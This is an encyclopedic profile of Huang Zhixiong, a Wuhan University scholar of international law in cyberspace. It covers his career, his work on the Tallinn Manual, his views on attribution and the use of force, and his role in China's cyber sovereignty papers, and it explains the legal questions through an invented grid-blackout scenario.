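# Huang Zhixiong, scholar of international law in cyberspace at Wuhan University

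## Education, university posts and the law he works on

Huang Zhixiong (黄志雄) is a professor of international law at Wuhan University, in central China. He works on the rules on what states may do to one another by cyber operation, an action through computer networks meant to spy on, disrupt, damage or control a target. Lawyers outside China know him mainly through the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 book in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to such operations. Huang was the only Chinese expert on the panel of 20, according to *Professor Huang Zhixiong Made a Trip to Estonia for Academic Exchange*, a Wuhan University notice about a conference he attended in May 2015. By June 2018 he had translated the entire 600-page book into Chinese. The University of Exeter's *Leading Chinese professor visits Exeter Law School* (2018) mentions the translation and a long research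 project with the Exeter lawyer Kubo Mačák on the rule of law in cyberspace. The project's findings appeared in the *Chinese Journal of International Law* in 2017.

Hosts abroad seem to have wanted him to offer a Chinese perspective as well as expertise. The title of his talk at Cambridge's Lauterpacht Centre for International Law described it as the view of a Chinese scholar. More than 50 people attended, including Harold Koh, a Yale professor and former Legal Adviser to the US State Department, according to Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong Went to British University for Academic Exchanges*. At Sheffield in May 2019 he offered "some personal reflections", and in the discussion afterwards he talked about the Chinese perspective and cyber sovereignty, the claim that a state's sovereign rights extend to networks, data and online activity within its territory. Few Chinese scholars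 had studied parts of this field in depth. In 2021, Huang and Ying's *The application of the principle of distinction in the cyber context* still described Chinese research on lawful targets in cyber war as fairly preliminary compared with Western work.

### Wuhan, Bern and the early books

Huang earned all three of his Chinese degrees at Wuhan University: a B.A. in 1996, a master's in law in 1999 and a doctorate in law in 2002. He began teaching there the same year he received his doctorate. These dates come from his undated Wuhan University staff profile, *Huang ZhiXiong*. The latest events it lists are from 2016, so it is a good source for the first half of his career but not for his current titles.

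In 2003 Huang did visiting research at Utrecht University in the Netherlands and at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Germany. In 2004, when he was already on the Wuhan staff, he took a further master's degree, in international law and economics, at the World Trade Institute in Bern, Switzerland. He spent time at Warsaw University in 2010 and the 2010–11 academic year at Harvard Law School as a visiting scholar on the US government's Fulbright exchange programme. In 2016 he returned to the Max Planck Institute and, in February, spent two weeks at Exeter's law school. Exeter was an obvious place for a cyber lawyer to go because, besides Mačák, its academics included Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual 2.0 project.

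Huang's Bern degree fits his first subject, development in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade agreements among its members. He wrote his doctoral thesis on this subject, and Wuhan University's press published it in 2005 as *Studies on Development Issues and International Development Law in the Framework of WTO*. Poorer members have long objected that it is unfair to hold unequal economies to identical obligations. International development law is a loose name for the rules and proposals meant to answer that complaint, such as longer deadlines or lighter duties for developing countries.

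Huang published two edited books in 2013, both with the China University of Political Science and Law's publishing house. One, on non-governmental organisations in international law, covered trends in their activity, their influence and the responses to them. He edited the other, *Contemporary Issues in International Humanitarian Law*, with Yang Guo. International humanitarian law governs how the parties may fight an armed conflict and whom they must protect, and much of Huang's later work applies it to computer networks.

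He moved into cyber law at about the same time. The earliest paper on the subject in his profile, also from 2013, is about a series of intergovernmental cyber conferences that began in London. Around 2016 he still listed climate change and China's position in the WTO among his research areas, and by then he had published more than 50 papers across international law. His concern with who writes the rules and whom they suit seems to carry over from his trade work. In his 2016 article *国际法在网络空间的适用* ("The application of international law in cyberspace"), he argued that Western states press for the application of existing law, and of some parts of it more than others, out of self-interest.

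### Posts since 2016

The author's note to that 2016 article gives his title as Luojia distinguished professor at the university's Institute of International Law. The title is the university's own and takes its name from the hill on which the campus stands. The note also lists him as a researcher at a national centre on territorial sovereignty and maritime rights. The institute is older and larger than any body devoted to the internet, and China's Ministry of Education counts it among its key research bases. Wuhan University's undated profile *Xiao Yongping* names Xiao, a specialist in private international law and sports law, as the institute's director.

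Huang was a deputy director of the institute for at least part of the 2010s. He held the post on 30 March 2017, when he briefed Chinese internet officials on the new manual, according to Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong made a special report for the International Cooperation Bureau* (2018). The university's institute news list gives him the same title at a meeting in Nairobi that May. He probably gave up the post soon afterwards. When he visited Sheffield and the London policy institute Chatham House in May and June 2019, Wuhan University's *Professor Zhixiong Huang's Academic Visit to the University of Sheffield and the Chatham House* called him vice dean of the Law School and simply a professor of the institute. Later notices describe him similarly.

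When Huang spoke at UN headquarters in New York in March 2023, he was still vice dean and also director of Wuhan University's Institute for Cyberspace Governance (网络治理研究院), according to the university's *Professor Huang Zhixiong went to the United Nations Headquarters*. The institute researches internet law and policy. Its name varies across the university's English pages, as does Huang's title there, which is sometimes director and sometimes dean.

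Two reports from September 2024 confirm both posts. China Daily's *Huang Zhixiong* lists them in an account of a seminar in Beijing on 3 September. The Law School lists them again in Wuhan University's *Professors from Law School participated in the 62nd Annual Session*, which covers a meeting in Bangkok later that month. Huang attended the Bangkok meeting as special rapporteur for the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), an intergovernmental body that advises its member states on international law. Huang Jiefang, who spoke on outer space law at the same session, is a different professor at the same Wuhan institute.

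No later source confirms whether Huang Zhixiong still directs the Institute for Cyberspace Governance or is still vice dean. In April 2026 Sun Jin, a competition lawyer at Wuhan, appeared as the institute's executive dean (执行院长) on the team page of Sun and Yusufu's *全球人工智能治理的立法观察* (2026), a survey of AI legislation around the world. Sun presented the survey in Hong Kong on 14 April, according to Wuhan University (2026). Sun's post does not establish that he replaced Huang, because Chinese research institutes often have an executive dean who runs daily operations under a dean. Huang's absence from the team page is also weak evidence that he was replaced, since the team consisted of two people.

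### One blackout, three legal questions

Huang studies how international law applies to cases like this invented one. Hackers in a country called Norland break into the system that controls the power grid of its neighbour, Sudland. Sudland's capital loses power for four days in January. Two generators burn out, and several hospital patients die when their ventilators stop.

Sudland's lawyers would want to know whether this was a use of force. The law on this is found chiefly in the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself against an "armed attack". The drafters of 1945 had armies and bombers in mind, so lawyers now commonly ask whether the effects of a cyber operation resemble those of a conventional weapon. Burnt-out generators and dead patients do resemble those effects. The case for calling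 this a use of force would be much weaker if the lights had only gone off for an hour.

An operation can break international law without being a use of force. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a teaching case from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, intelligence services black out another state's grid after tampering with equipment on its way to the operator. *Scenario 03* raises two alternatives to classing this as a use of force, namely intervention in the other state's internal affairs and violation of its sovereignty. The classification affects how the victim may respond. The International Court of Justice takes the view that only the gravest uses of force amount to an armed attack, so the victim could suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force.

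Sudland would also have to show that Norland was responsible, which requires attribution, meaning proof that the act counts in law as Norland's own. Tracing the break-in to a computer in Norland is not enough, since anyone might have been using it. If the hackers are officers of Norland's army or intelligence service, Norland is responsible, because a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs. A worked example on the Cyber Policy Portal applies that rule to armed forces that destroy the servers of a foreign military headquarters and cut it off from its ships at sea. If the hackers are private citizens, Norland is responsible for the blackout only if it instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopted the act as its own.

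States can exploit that gap by leaving such work to outsiders, and evidence is hard to find in any case. Huang and Ying point out that people can usually see where a missile came from, but a cyber operation gives off no smoke. If Sudland strikes back at a state that had nothing to do with the blackout, Sudland itself breaks the law.

If the two countries are now at war, international humanitarian law applies and binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. (CCDCOE's *Cyber operations as a trigger of the law of armed conflict* treats it as doubtful that a temporary, reversible grid failure like the blackout could itself trigger that law, unless death, injury or physical destruction was foreseeable.) Would the law allow Norland's army to shut down the Sudland grid again?

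The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that this principle applies at all times when the parties to a conflict use information technology. A power station is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and putting it out of action brings a definite military advantage. Enemy ownership alone is not enough. Huang and Ying insist on both conditions, including for objects that soldiers and civilians share.

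Most of a modern grid falls into that shared class. Suppose the same lines feed an air defence radar and a children's hospital. The radar may well make the lines a military objective, but under the principle of proportionality Norland must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and hold off if the harm would be excessive. This principle is harder to apply to a network than to a bridge, because damage can spread through connected systems that the attacker never examined.

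The word "attack" causes confusion throughout this field because it has two legal meanings. *“Attack” as a Term of Art in International Law*, an article on cyber operations, distinguishes them. In the law on the use of force, an "armed attack" entitles a state to defend itself. In humanitarian law, an "attack" is a particular kind of military operation, to which the restrictions on targeting apply. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 defines a cyber attack in this second sense as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Burning out a city's generators qualifies, but switching them off for an afternoon may not, even if the whole city loses power. In that case, many of the rules that protect civilians from attack would not apply.

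### The Tallinn Manual

No treaty deals specifically with cyber warfare, and states have said relatively little about the subject. The Tallinn Manual is an attempt by experts to fill this gap. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, the Estonian capital, hosted the work, and Cambridge University Press published the first edition in 2013. NATO accredits the centre, but the manual is not NATO policy and is not legally binding. Its authority depends on whether governments and courts find its reading of existing law convincing.

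The book consists of numbered rules, each with a commentary that explains the experts' reasoning and records their disagreements. The first edition, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, separates the law on going to war from the law on fighting one. Rules 10 to 17 cover the ban on force and the right of self-defence, and two more cover the UN Security Council and regional organisations. A second part, starting at Rule 20, covers armed conflict.

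That left out nearly everything states do to each other online, most of which happens in peacetime and causes no deaths. The second edition, which Huang helped write, also covered peacetime operations.

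## How international law applies to cyber operations: writings and the Tallinn Manual, 2013 to 2018

On 14 November 2013, eight months after the first edition of the Tallinn Manual appeared, Huang presented his views on it to colleagues in a lecture on cyber security at Wuhan University's Institute of International Law. That June, a UN group of government experts from countries including China, Russia, the United States and Britain had agreed that international law applies to states' use of information technology. Huang was fairly hopeful, and took the group's report and the results of an intergovernmental conference in Seoul as signs that states were readier to cooperate, according to the university's *International Law Salon* (2018). He also saw two camps, one American and European and the other Chinese and Russian, and thought the exposure of the US surveillance programme PRISM that year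 had deeply affected the balance between them.

His lecture of 27 March 2014 was harsher. According to another *International Law Salon* notice (2018), Huang said that Western governments were exaggerating the threat of "cyber war" and militarising their cyber security policies, and that Western international lawyers had a prominent part in this. He traced talk of cyber war from the 1990s through a lull after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Interest revived with the operations against Estonia in 2007 and the later Stuxnet worm, which struck Iran's nuclear facilities.

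### Attribution and the hacker with no uniform

Attribution had come up in the discussion after the 2013 lecture, and Huang treated it at length in *论网络攻击在国际法上的归因* ("The attribution of cyber attacks in international law"), a 2014 article in the Chinese journal *Global Law Review*. He wrote that private hackers carry out most known cyber operations and can easily hide who and where they are. Some Western scholars had therefore proposed looser tests for holding a state responsible. Huang examined three such proposals and rejected them all.

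He started from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Article 8 makes a state responsible for the acts of private people it instructs, directs or controls, but lawyers disagree about how much control that takes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for violations by rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and armed them and helped to select their targets. Responsibility would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. In the case of Duško Tadić in 1999, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control", meaning that the state equips or finances an armed group and helps to plan its military activity in general.

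The choice of test would matter in the invented blackout in Sudland. If Norland funded an organised hacking group and helped plan its campaigns, but gave no order about the power grid, it might be responsible under the looser test, overall control, but probably not under the stricter one. Supporters of overall control argued that the stricter test lets governments hide behind hired hackers and leaves the victims of even the worst operations without justice.

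Huang replied that the Tadić judges were answering a different question, whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict. The International Court of Justice returned to the effective control test in 2007, when deciding whether Serbia was responsible for genocide. The Tadić judges themselves had kept a stricter test for individuals and loose groups, which is what most hackers are. Huang also argued that the difficulty of tracing hackers counted against his opponents' position, because if it is easy to blame the wrong country, the law should require more proof, above all when the victim wants to respond with force.

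The next proposal, "imputed responsibility", would treat an operation as a state's own act if the state had failed to stop people on its territory from launching it. Huang accepted that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. But a state that breaks this duty is responsible for its failure to act, not for the attack itself. The victim can demand redress for that failure but cannot bomb the negligent state in self-defence, as it could if the attack legally counted as that state's own. Supporters of the idea pointed to the US war against the Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaeda. Huang considered that war exceptional and a doubtful precedent.

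Jason Healey made the most radical suggestion, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He thought policymakers should ask who is responsible for an operation before they ask who carried it out, and should hold states to account for operations launched from their territory or by their citizens. Huang answered with the Estonian case, in which investigators had traced the traffic to about 85,000 computers in 178 countries, most of them hijacked without their owners' knowledge. He also noted that the Tallinn Manual gives no weight to where an operation comes from.

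Huang's distinction between failing to prevent an attack and committing one is convincing, and it limits the risk of war between states that have no dispute with each other. He is less convincing on what the victim should do instead. He relies on better technology and good-faith cooperation to resolve uncertainty about the facts, but a government that secretly hires hackers has a strong reason not to cooperate. He also wrote with China's position in mind, warning that looser rules would make it easier for Western states to pressure and discredit countries such as China.

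Huang's view of the legal rule itself is close to the orthodox one. CCDCOE's *Attribution* likewise holds that private conduct counts as a state's own only in specific circumstances. It also reports that Australia, Germany, France and other states see no duty to publish their decisions on attribution, which they regard as a national prerogative. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking whether an accusing state has applied the strict test Huang wants.

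### Objections to the first manual on the use of force

In May 2015 Huang criticized the manual at a conference in Estonia held by its host, the CCDCOE. His talk was titled "Countering Cyber Warfare with a War on Cyber Warfare?", according to Wuhan University. Later that year he published an article in Chinese on the same subject in the journal *Modern Law Science*. He explains his objections in detail in the 2014 lecture and in his 2016 article, "The application of international law in cyberspace".

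Huang agreed with the manual that cyber operations can be uses of force, and that an armed attack, which permits self-defence, is graver than other uses of force. He disagreed with its test for identifying both, which compares the "scale and effects" of a cyber operation with those of a conventional one. He called this test uncertain and said it invites subjective and arbitrary judgements.

The manual's second edition lists eight factors for assessing whether a cyber operation is a use of force: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, measurability of effects, military character, state involvement and presumed legality. Wang Meili and Chen Yu (2019), in *论网络空间中的禁止使用武力原则* ("The prohibition of the use of force in cyberspace"), report that Michael Schmitt, who devised seven of the eight, did not intend them as a formula. Their weight depends on the context, and states make the final decision.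 This considerably supports Huang's position, since the state that decides may well be the one that wants to retaliate.

He also argued that grave consequences are necessary but not sufficient to show that a state has used force. A country may poison a river and kill people downstream, or impose sanctions that cause starvation. States do not treat either act as a use of force, although the deaths resemble those of war. Harold Koh, as legal adviser to the US State Department, had argued that if malicious code opens a dam and floods the people below, the law should treat it like a bomb because the result is the same.

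The two examples conflict less than they seem to, because Koh's is a hostile act against a particular target, while the polluter may have no hostile aim. According to Wang and Chen, Huang belongs to a group of Chinese scholars who would weigh an operation's means, consequences, purpose and scope together. That test could distinguish Koh's dam example from the river pollution. But it is no more precise than the manual's eight factors, so it does not resolve the vagueness Huang criticized.

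Huang's sharpest complaint was that the manual lowers the threshold for self-defence. He objected to self-defence against private groups, to self-defence before an attack has happened, and to the idea that an operation without physical damage could be an armed attack. The manual's experts never agreed on this last point, and some who worked on the second edition thought a market collapse could be catastrophic enough to qualify. The manual allows a state to strike first only against an imminent attack.

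The American international lawyer Julian Ku (2017), in *How China's Views on the Law of Jus ad Bellum Will Shape*, found Chinese scholars uniformly sceptical of self-defence before an attack, so Huang's position on that issue was widely shared in China. His position on self-defence against private groups had less support there. China supported the US claim of self-defence after the attacks of September 2001, and Xu Mincai, a leading Chinese authority, accepts that a state may defend itself against a group such as al-Qaeda.

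Huang saw a double standard in the manual's treatment of Stuxnet, a worm that American media had attributed to the United States and Israel. In the 2016 article he wrote that Stuxnet plainly met the manual's own test for an armed attack, and that the authors refused to say so because it would have embarrassed the US government. His own footnote weakens the charge, since it records that some of the experts did think Stuxnet crossed the threshold, while the commentary noted a lack of international agreement that any cyber operation had yet done so.

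His criticism of the manual's authority was stronger. Schmitt had presented its rules as unanimously adopted and as reflecting customary international law, which binds states because they follow a practice and accept it as law. Huang replied that there was too little state practice to support many of the rules. He thought Western experts had taken rules from other settings and were making new law while presenting it as existing law. The Statute of the International Court of Justice treats scholars' writings as only a subsidiary means of determining the law.

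### Existing law and new law

In the 2016 article, Huang places these complaints within a wider argument about who makes the rules. Writing for Chinese readers, he called Western governments' position one-sided and hypocritical. He disclosed in a footnote that he was by then a member of the second manual's expert group.

Huang argued that Western states stress two bodies of existing law. In his view, human rights law, especially on free expression, lets them object when other governments control the internet, and the law on the use of force gives them legal grounds for military action against threats from abroad. He did not deny that both apply to cyberspace. He considered online speech a form of speech, and after the cyber operations in the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, he saw no reason to exempt such operations from international humanitarian law.

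He wanted the basic principles of the UN Charter, including sovereignty, non-intervention and the ban on force, to take priority over exceptions such as self-defence. He also called for restraint in extending old rules to new facts while there were few real cases and little agreement among states.

Huang wrote that Britain and the United States opposed a general treaty on cyberspace because they doubted that anyone could enforce it and feared that it would help authoritarian governments control the internet. He thought they also opposed it because existing law took shape under Western leadership and suits Western interests. He countered that existing law had gaps, since no arms control treaty fit an arms race in software and it was unclear how an operation that spreads through shared networks could comply with humanitarian law. He also found the opposition inconsistent, since European states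 had drawn up a special treaty on cybercrime in 2001 and were urging the rest of the world to join it.

Huang suspected that Western states also wanted new rules but preferred to make them through custom, which he argued has vaguer standards of proof than a treaty and gives powerful states more say. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese soldiers with stealing American companies' secrets online. China denied the charges. Huang read the case as an attempt to set a precedent that would make economic espionage unlawful but not other spying.

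This position shares a practical aim with his 2014 article, although the two seem inconsistent at first. In the article, he rejected special rules for attribution and defended the old ones. Huang resisted changes that would make it easier to blame a state or strike back at it, and he favoured new law that might restrain the military use of networks.

The last part of the article describes rivalry between a Western camp and one led by China and Russia. It also describes a fragmented system in which governments might label the same cyber intrusion a crime, terrorism, a use of force or an armed attack. Huang saw some early convergence but expected a long contest over the rules. He wanted the UN to be the main forum and suggested that its General Assembly adopt a declaration of principles.

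He advised China to take a larger part in writing the rules and to improve its legal arguments. He acknowledged that these arguments were weak because China had promoted cyber sovereignty without settling its theoretical basis, its content or the standards for applying it.

### Inside the second manual

The CCDCOE had announced the second edition in early 2014. By 31 March 2016 the text was nearly finished, and Huang described it to his Wuhan colleagues. According to Wuhan University's *International Law Salon Newsletter* (2018), he thought it improved on the first edition because the experts came from more countries, took more account of governments' comments, and concentrated on the law as it is. He outlined 15 chapters, on subjects including sovereignty, human rights, diplomacy and the law of the sea. The disputed points he mentioned included jurisdiction over data and how much a state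 must do to prevent harm from its own networks.

Huang still had doubts about the manual after joining its group of experts. He spoke of a tension between scholarly opinion and lawmaking by experts, and of another between rules with little basis in existing law and the wish to advance the law. The commentary does not identify which experts held which views, so it is hard to say what Huang changed in the manual.

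The Social Sciences Academic Press in Beijing published Huang's Chinese translation of the Tallinn Manual, dated 2017. Two years later, Wang and Chen quoted from his translation to criticise the manual.

### Common ground with the West

Huang and Mačák's English article of July 2017, *Towards the International Rule of Law in Cyberspace*, took a milder view of the rivalry between China and the West. Huang and Mačák (2017) examined five supposed areas of contention: how to identify and develop the law, how to govern cyberspace, how sovereignty applies, whether cyberspace is being militarised, and whether cyber espionage is legal. They concluded that it is wrong to picture the two sides as sharply divided camps, and saw a general movement towards agreement, "even if modest in scope and velocity".

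Huang's earlier article and Ku's essay show some of the differences and common ground between China and the West. China wanted new treaties and the West preferred existing rules, but since 2013 both had accepted that existing law applies. China and many developing countries also wanted to give intergovernmental bodies such as the UN more responsibility for internet governance. Western states resisted, and Huang complained of American influence over the private organisation that manages internet addresses. Both sides still negotiated in the UN expert group.

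Chinese and Western positions on sovereignty differed more in emphasis than in practice. Huang accused Western lawyers of playing sovereignty down, but he also pointed out that the United States had passed several laws for close surveillance of the internet, and the second Tallinn Manual has a chapter on sovereignty. On militarisation, China feared that talk of self-defence would turn networks into a battlefield, while the United States insisted on specifying when a cyber operation counts as force. China's cyber strategy of March 2017 endorsed the UN Charter's ban on force, though Ku found that it barely addressed how the ban would apply online.

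The most concrete example of agreement is on espionage. Huang had rejected the American distinction between stealing trade secrets and other spying as a distortion of existing law. But in 2015 China and the United States each promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property, which gave the distinction some political recognition, whatever its legal status.

The change of tone since 2016 may be partly due to a European co-author and an international readership. The facts had changed little in a year, and the earlier article had already mentioned convergence, though it gave more weight to the camps. Ku, writing in the same year as Huang and Mačák, was much less hopeful and thought the United States and China were very unlikely to agree on force in cyberspace, because they read the Charter's rules on self-defence so differently everywhere else.

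On 14 May 2018 Huang visited Exeter, in Britain, where he and his hosts agreed to set up a joint research group on international cyber law, according to the University of Exeter. He gave his Cambridge talk on 16 May, probably in the same year. Wuhan University reported that he discussed the current state of the law, its main controversies and its prospects before an audience that included Koh, whose arguments he had criticised in print.

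Nicholas Tsagourias, whose work on attribution Huang had cited in 2014, hosted him at Sheffield in 2019. A few days later they joined Mačák and Elizabeth Wilmshurst at Chatham House to discuss how sovereignty and non-intervention apply online, according to Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong Visited the UK for Academic Exchanges*.

### The forecast ten years on

Huang's expectation of a long contest has held up so far. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), an American think tank, found that the vast majority of states had not said how they thought international law applies to cyberspace. Those that had done so sometimes disagreed about whether an entire body of law applied. By October 2026, only 37 of the UN's 193 members had published a position, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), an article from the UN's disarmament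 research institute.

The count is weaker evidence for the forecast than it may seem, because a government that stays silent does not necessarily disagree. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that some governments lack the lawyers to form a view and that others would rather stay out of great-power quarrels. The positions that states have taken are better evidence. EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, describes China as accepting the Charter's principles online while maintaining that it remains unclear exactly how self-defence, state responsibility and humanitarian law apply. In 2021 Huang and Ying still saw no consensus on humanitarian law. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) still describes rival camps.

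There have also been changes, some of them in the direction Huang wanted. In resolutions of 2015 and 2021, all UN members endorsed 11 norms of responsible behaviour and the conclusion that international law applies in full (Song and Pehamberger, 2026). Since 2019 they have also been able to negotiate in a UN working group that Russia proposed, which is open to every state, whereas the older expert group had a limited membership.

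His picture of two camps has proved less accurate than his forecast. Brazil, for example, accepts that humanitarian and human rights law apply online, as Western states do. But according to EU Cyber Direct, it has also warned that an unlimited right of self-defence could legitimise cyberspace as a military domain, which is very close to what Huang told his colleagues in 2014.

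## Cyber sovereignty and advice to governments, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, Huang conceded that China had no settled theory of cyber sovereignty. That year he also took charge of a major research project on how China could take part in making international rules for cyberspace, funded by the National Social Science Fund, a Chinese state fund. One result was *On Cyber Sovereignty*, a book he edited for the Beijing press that also published his translation of the Tallinn Manual. According to the Wuhan University notice *The First Academic Work on Network Sovereignty Led by WHU was Published*, twelve specialists worked on the book, from institutions such as Peking University and the Shanghai Institute for International Studies and from the Foreign Ministry's department of treaty and law. The notice is undated but lists Huang as deputy director, a title he held in 2017.

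The Chinese government had adopted the idea of cyber sovereignty well before these scholars set out to explain it. Yankova (2023), in *Архитектура концепции киберсуверенитета КНР* ("The architecture of China's cyber sovereignty concept"), traces the term to a Chinese white paper of 2010. President Xi Jinping presented it to a foreign audience in November 2014 at the first World Internet Conference, organised by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The organisers hoped delegates would endorse a declaration, but they handed out the English text late at night, when many people had left, and nobody signed it. A year later Xi put respect for cyber sovereignty first among four principles for governing the internet.

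### The joint paper of 2021

In October 2019 three Chinese institutions, including Wuhan University, published *Sovereignty in Cyberspace: Theory and Practice*, an account of cyber sovereignty. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace paper unveiled* (Zhou and Wang, 2019) described it as a guide for writing online norms. The second version, Wuhan University's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), listed six more bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Cybersecurity Association of China.

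Neither of those versions named individual authors. The third, *Sovereignty in Cyberspace: Theory and Practice*, version 3.0 (2021), lists a group of ten experts with Huang as convener. Nicholas Tsagourias, the Sheffield lawyer who had hosted him in 2019, was the only member from a foreign university. The ten published the text jointly without indicating who wrote which part, so its wording is not proof of Huang's own views.

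The group defined sovereignty in cyberspace as the "internal supremacy and external independence" that a state enjoys over the networks, users, conduct, data and information in its territory. They derived four rights from this:

- **Independence:** a state may choose its own path of internet development and its own policies without outside interference.
- **Equality:** it may take part in international rule-making on the same footing as any other state.
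- **Jurisdiction:** it may pass laws for the networks, users and data in its territory, administer them, and try cases in its courts.
- **Defence:** it may build up its cyber security and take lawful and reasonable measures, within the UN Charter, against infringement from abroad.

A state's jurisdiction can also cover conduct in other countries if that conduct has a genuine and substantial connection to the state. The experts added that a state may exercise jurisdiction abroad only as far as is necessary and reasonable. This part of the text matters in practice because Cong (2024), in *The Spatial Expansion of China's Digital Sovereignty*, finds that China is starting to extend its regulatory power beyond its borders.

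The group also listed states' duties. States must not enter or sabotage one another's networks, spy through them, or interfere in one another's internal affairs, for example by backing separatists online. They must not knowingly let others use their territory for operations that harm another state's security, a duty Huang had accepted in his 2014 article on attribution. They must also protect the lawful rights of people and organisations under their jurisdiction, and promote openness and freedom while keeping order.

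The experts took a side in a dispute among governments over the legal force of sovereignty in cyberspace. They called sovereignty a binding principle and rule, and gave unauthorised entry into another state's systems as an example of a breach. In the invented blackout, Norland's officers would probably have violated Sudland's sovereignty as soon as they broke into the grid's control system, even if they had never cut the power.

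Western governments disagree about how sovereignty applies to cyber intrusions. France takes a similarly strict view, according to *Legal power play in cyberspace* (Pijpers, 2024), a paper for a Helsinki centre that studies hybrid threats. Germany, Canada and the Netherlands would exempt intrusions with negligible effects. Britain is not persuaded that a rule on sovereignty exists separately from the ban on intervention. This disagreement allowed a Chinese-led group to cite French, German, Dutch and Finnish statements in its own support.

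The 2021 text's ban on spying does not distinguish the theft of trade secrets from other espionage, a distinction Huang had already rejected. Read literally, the ban would forbid much of the ordinary intelligence work that every major power does.

The experts also set limits on how states may use their sovereignty. States should follow international law, keep their networks compatible with everyone else's and prevent the internet from fragmenting. They should not use cyber security as a pretext for breaking trade rules, excluding other countries or endangering the global supply chain. Most of these limits protect other states and foreign companies, and they offer much less to a country's own residents. The last few look like a response to restrictions on Chinese technology firms.

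### Censorship and human rights

The main objection to cyber sovereignty is that it gives governments a licence to censor. Hao, a Chinese author who has set out the criticisms, describes a conflict between freedom of speech and state intervention in the name of sovereignty. Critics usually have China's internet firewalls in mind.

The 2021 paper divides cyberspace into four layers: physical equipment, technical standards, applications, and the social layer of users and platforms. In the application layer, it allows a state to regulate online content and restrict information that harms the public interest. It also allows a state to stop foreign organisations from distorting facts in ways that damage its security. Yankova interprets the right of jurisdiction as including control of public opinion on websites, blogs and social media, and the power to hold users to account.

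The Chinese text gives states broader powers over content than the English one. In the English text, a state regulates content "in accordance with national and international law" and may ban foreign falsehoods only if they do serious damage. The Chinese sentence on content refers only to acting according to law (依法), adds that the state may guide (指导) the spread of information, and does not require the damage to be serious. Both versions say in a later paragraph, however, that states must follow international law whenever they exercise sovereignty.

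The experts replied to the general criticism by saying that practising sovereignty does not mean "sealing off the cyberspace". This addresses the worry that each country will build a separate internet, but it does not deal with speech, because a government can censor a network that stays connected to the rest of the world. The duty to protect users comes closer to doing so, but it covers only lawful rights and interests, and someone who makes a statement that their country's law forbids may have no lawful right to protect. The phrase "human rights" appears once in the paper, in a quotation from a 2016 declaration by the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa).

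Human rights law has a stricter test. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, a state may restrict speech only by law and only where necessary for certain aims, such as national security or the rights of others. China had signed but not ratified the treaty when the paper appeared. The experts required jurisdiction over conduct abroad to be necessary and reasonable, but they set no equivalent test for restricting content at home. They also listed Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, which bans distorting history and offending religious belief online, as an example of a state exercising its sovereignty, and expressed no reservation about it.

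Sovereignty does not have to lead to censorship. States regulated speech in their territory long before the internet, and human rights law limits that power without abolishing it. A government can accept the rule against foreign intrusion and reject the clauses on content, which is roughly the position of France and Germany. Huang's 2016 article is compatible with this view because he accepted in it that human rights law applies online, but the 2021 paper leaves a censored user with very little to rely on.

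The objection is stronger when states consider a new treaty. Pijpers explains that Western governments resist one partly because it would emphasise digital sovereignty and help to legitimise surveillance and censorship. The two sides had already clashed over this at the UN in 2019. McCarthy reported in *Could China’s strict cyber controls gain international acceptance?* that China recommended that states have the right to control the internet for the sake of social stability, and that a group of 27 countries then called for a "free, open" cyberspace.

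### From the experts' text to the government's

The Chinese government issued its own paper on sovereignty for the UN working group less than three months after the expert paper, in December 2021 (date from the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*). Much of the government's paper matches the experts' English text almost word for word, including the definition, the four rights, the four duties and the clauses on content.

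The government cut the references to Xi and the survey of other countries' practice. It also specified that the ban on espionage covers mass surveillance and the theft of personal information. In English it called sovereignty a binding "principle", whereas the experts had written "principle and rule". The Chinese version keeps both words. The difference could matter to a government like Britain's, which accepts sovereignty as a principle but doubts that it is a rule. In both versions, however, the Chinese government treats a breach of sovereignty as a wrongful act.

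This overlap is the best evidence that work Huang led entered official policy. It does not prove that he shaped the policy, because the government named no drafters and the experts were elaborating a principle Xi had announced years earlier. Officials may have copied the paper, or both groups may have worked from a common draft.

### Appointments and invitations

Huang's longest-running international post is special rapporteur of the working group on international law in cyberspace at the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO). AALCO elected him on the Chinese government's recommendation, according to Wuhan University's *Chinese Expert was Elected the Special Rapporteur of AALCO Cyberspace International Law*. He was the first Chinese holder of the post. The notice is undated but seems to come from 2016, and he still held the post at the Bangkok meeting in September 2024. His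 university expected the appointment to give China and other Asian and African countries more say over the rules, which was also the aim of his research project.

In late May 2016, Huang proposed a new global convention on cybercrime at an AALCO event on the subject, held during a session of the UN's crime commission. The UN General Assembly adopted such a convention in December 2024, but no known source shows that Huang attended the negotiations, and other advocates of a treaty, above all Russia, had far more influence on them.

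He also worked with the Cyberspace Administration of China. On 13 and 14 December 2016 he attended the second meeting of a China–Europe expert group on the digital economy and cyber security in Yangzhou, China. Wuhan University's news list indicates that the administration invited him.

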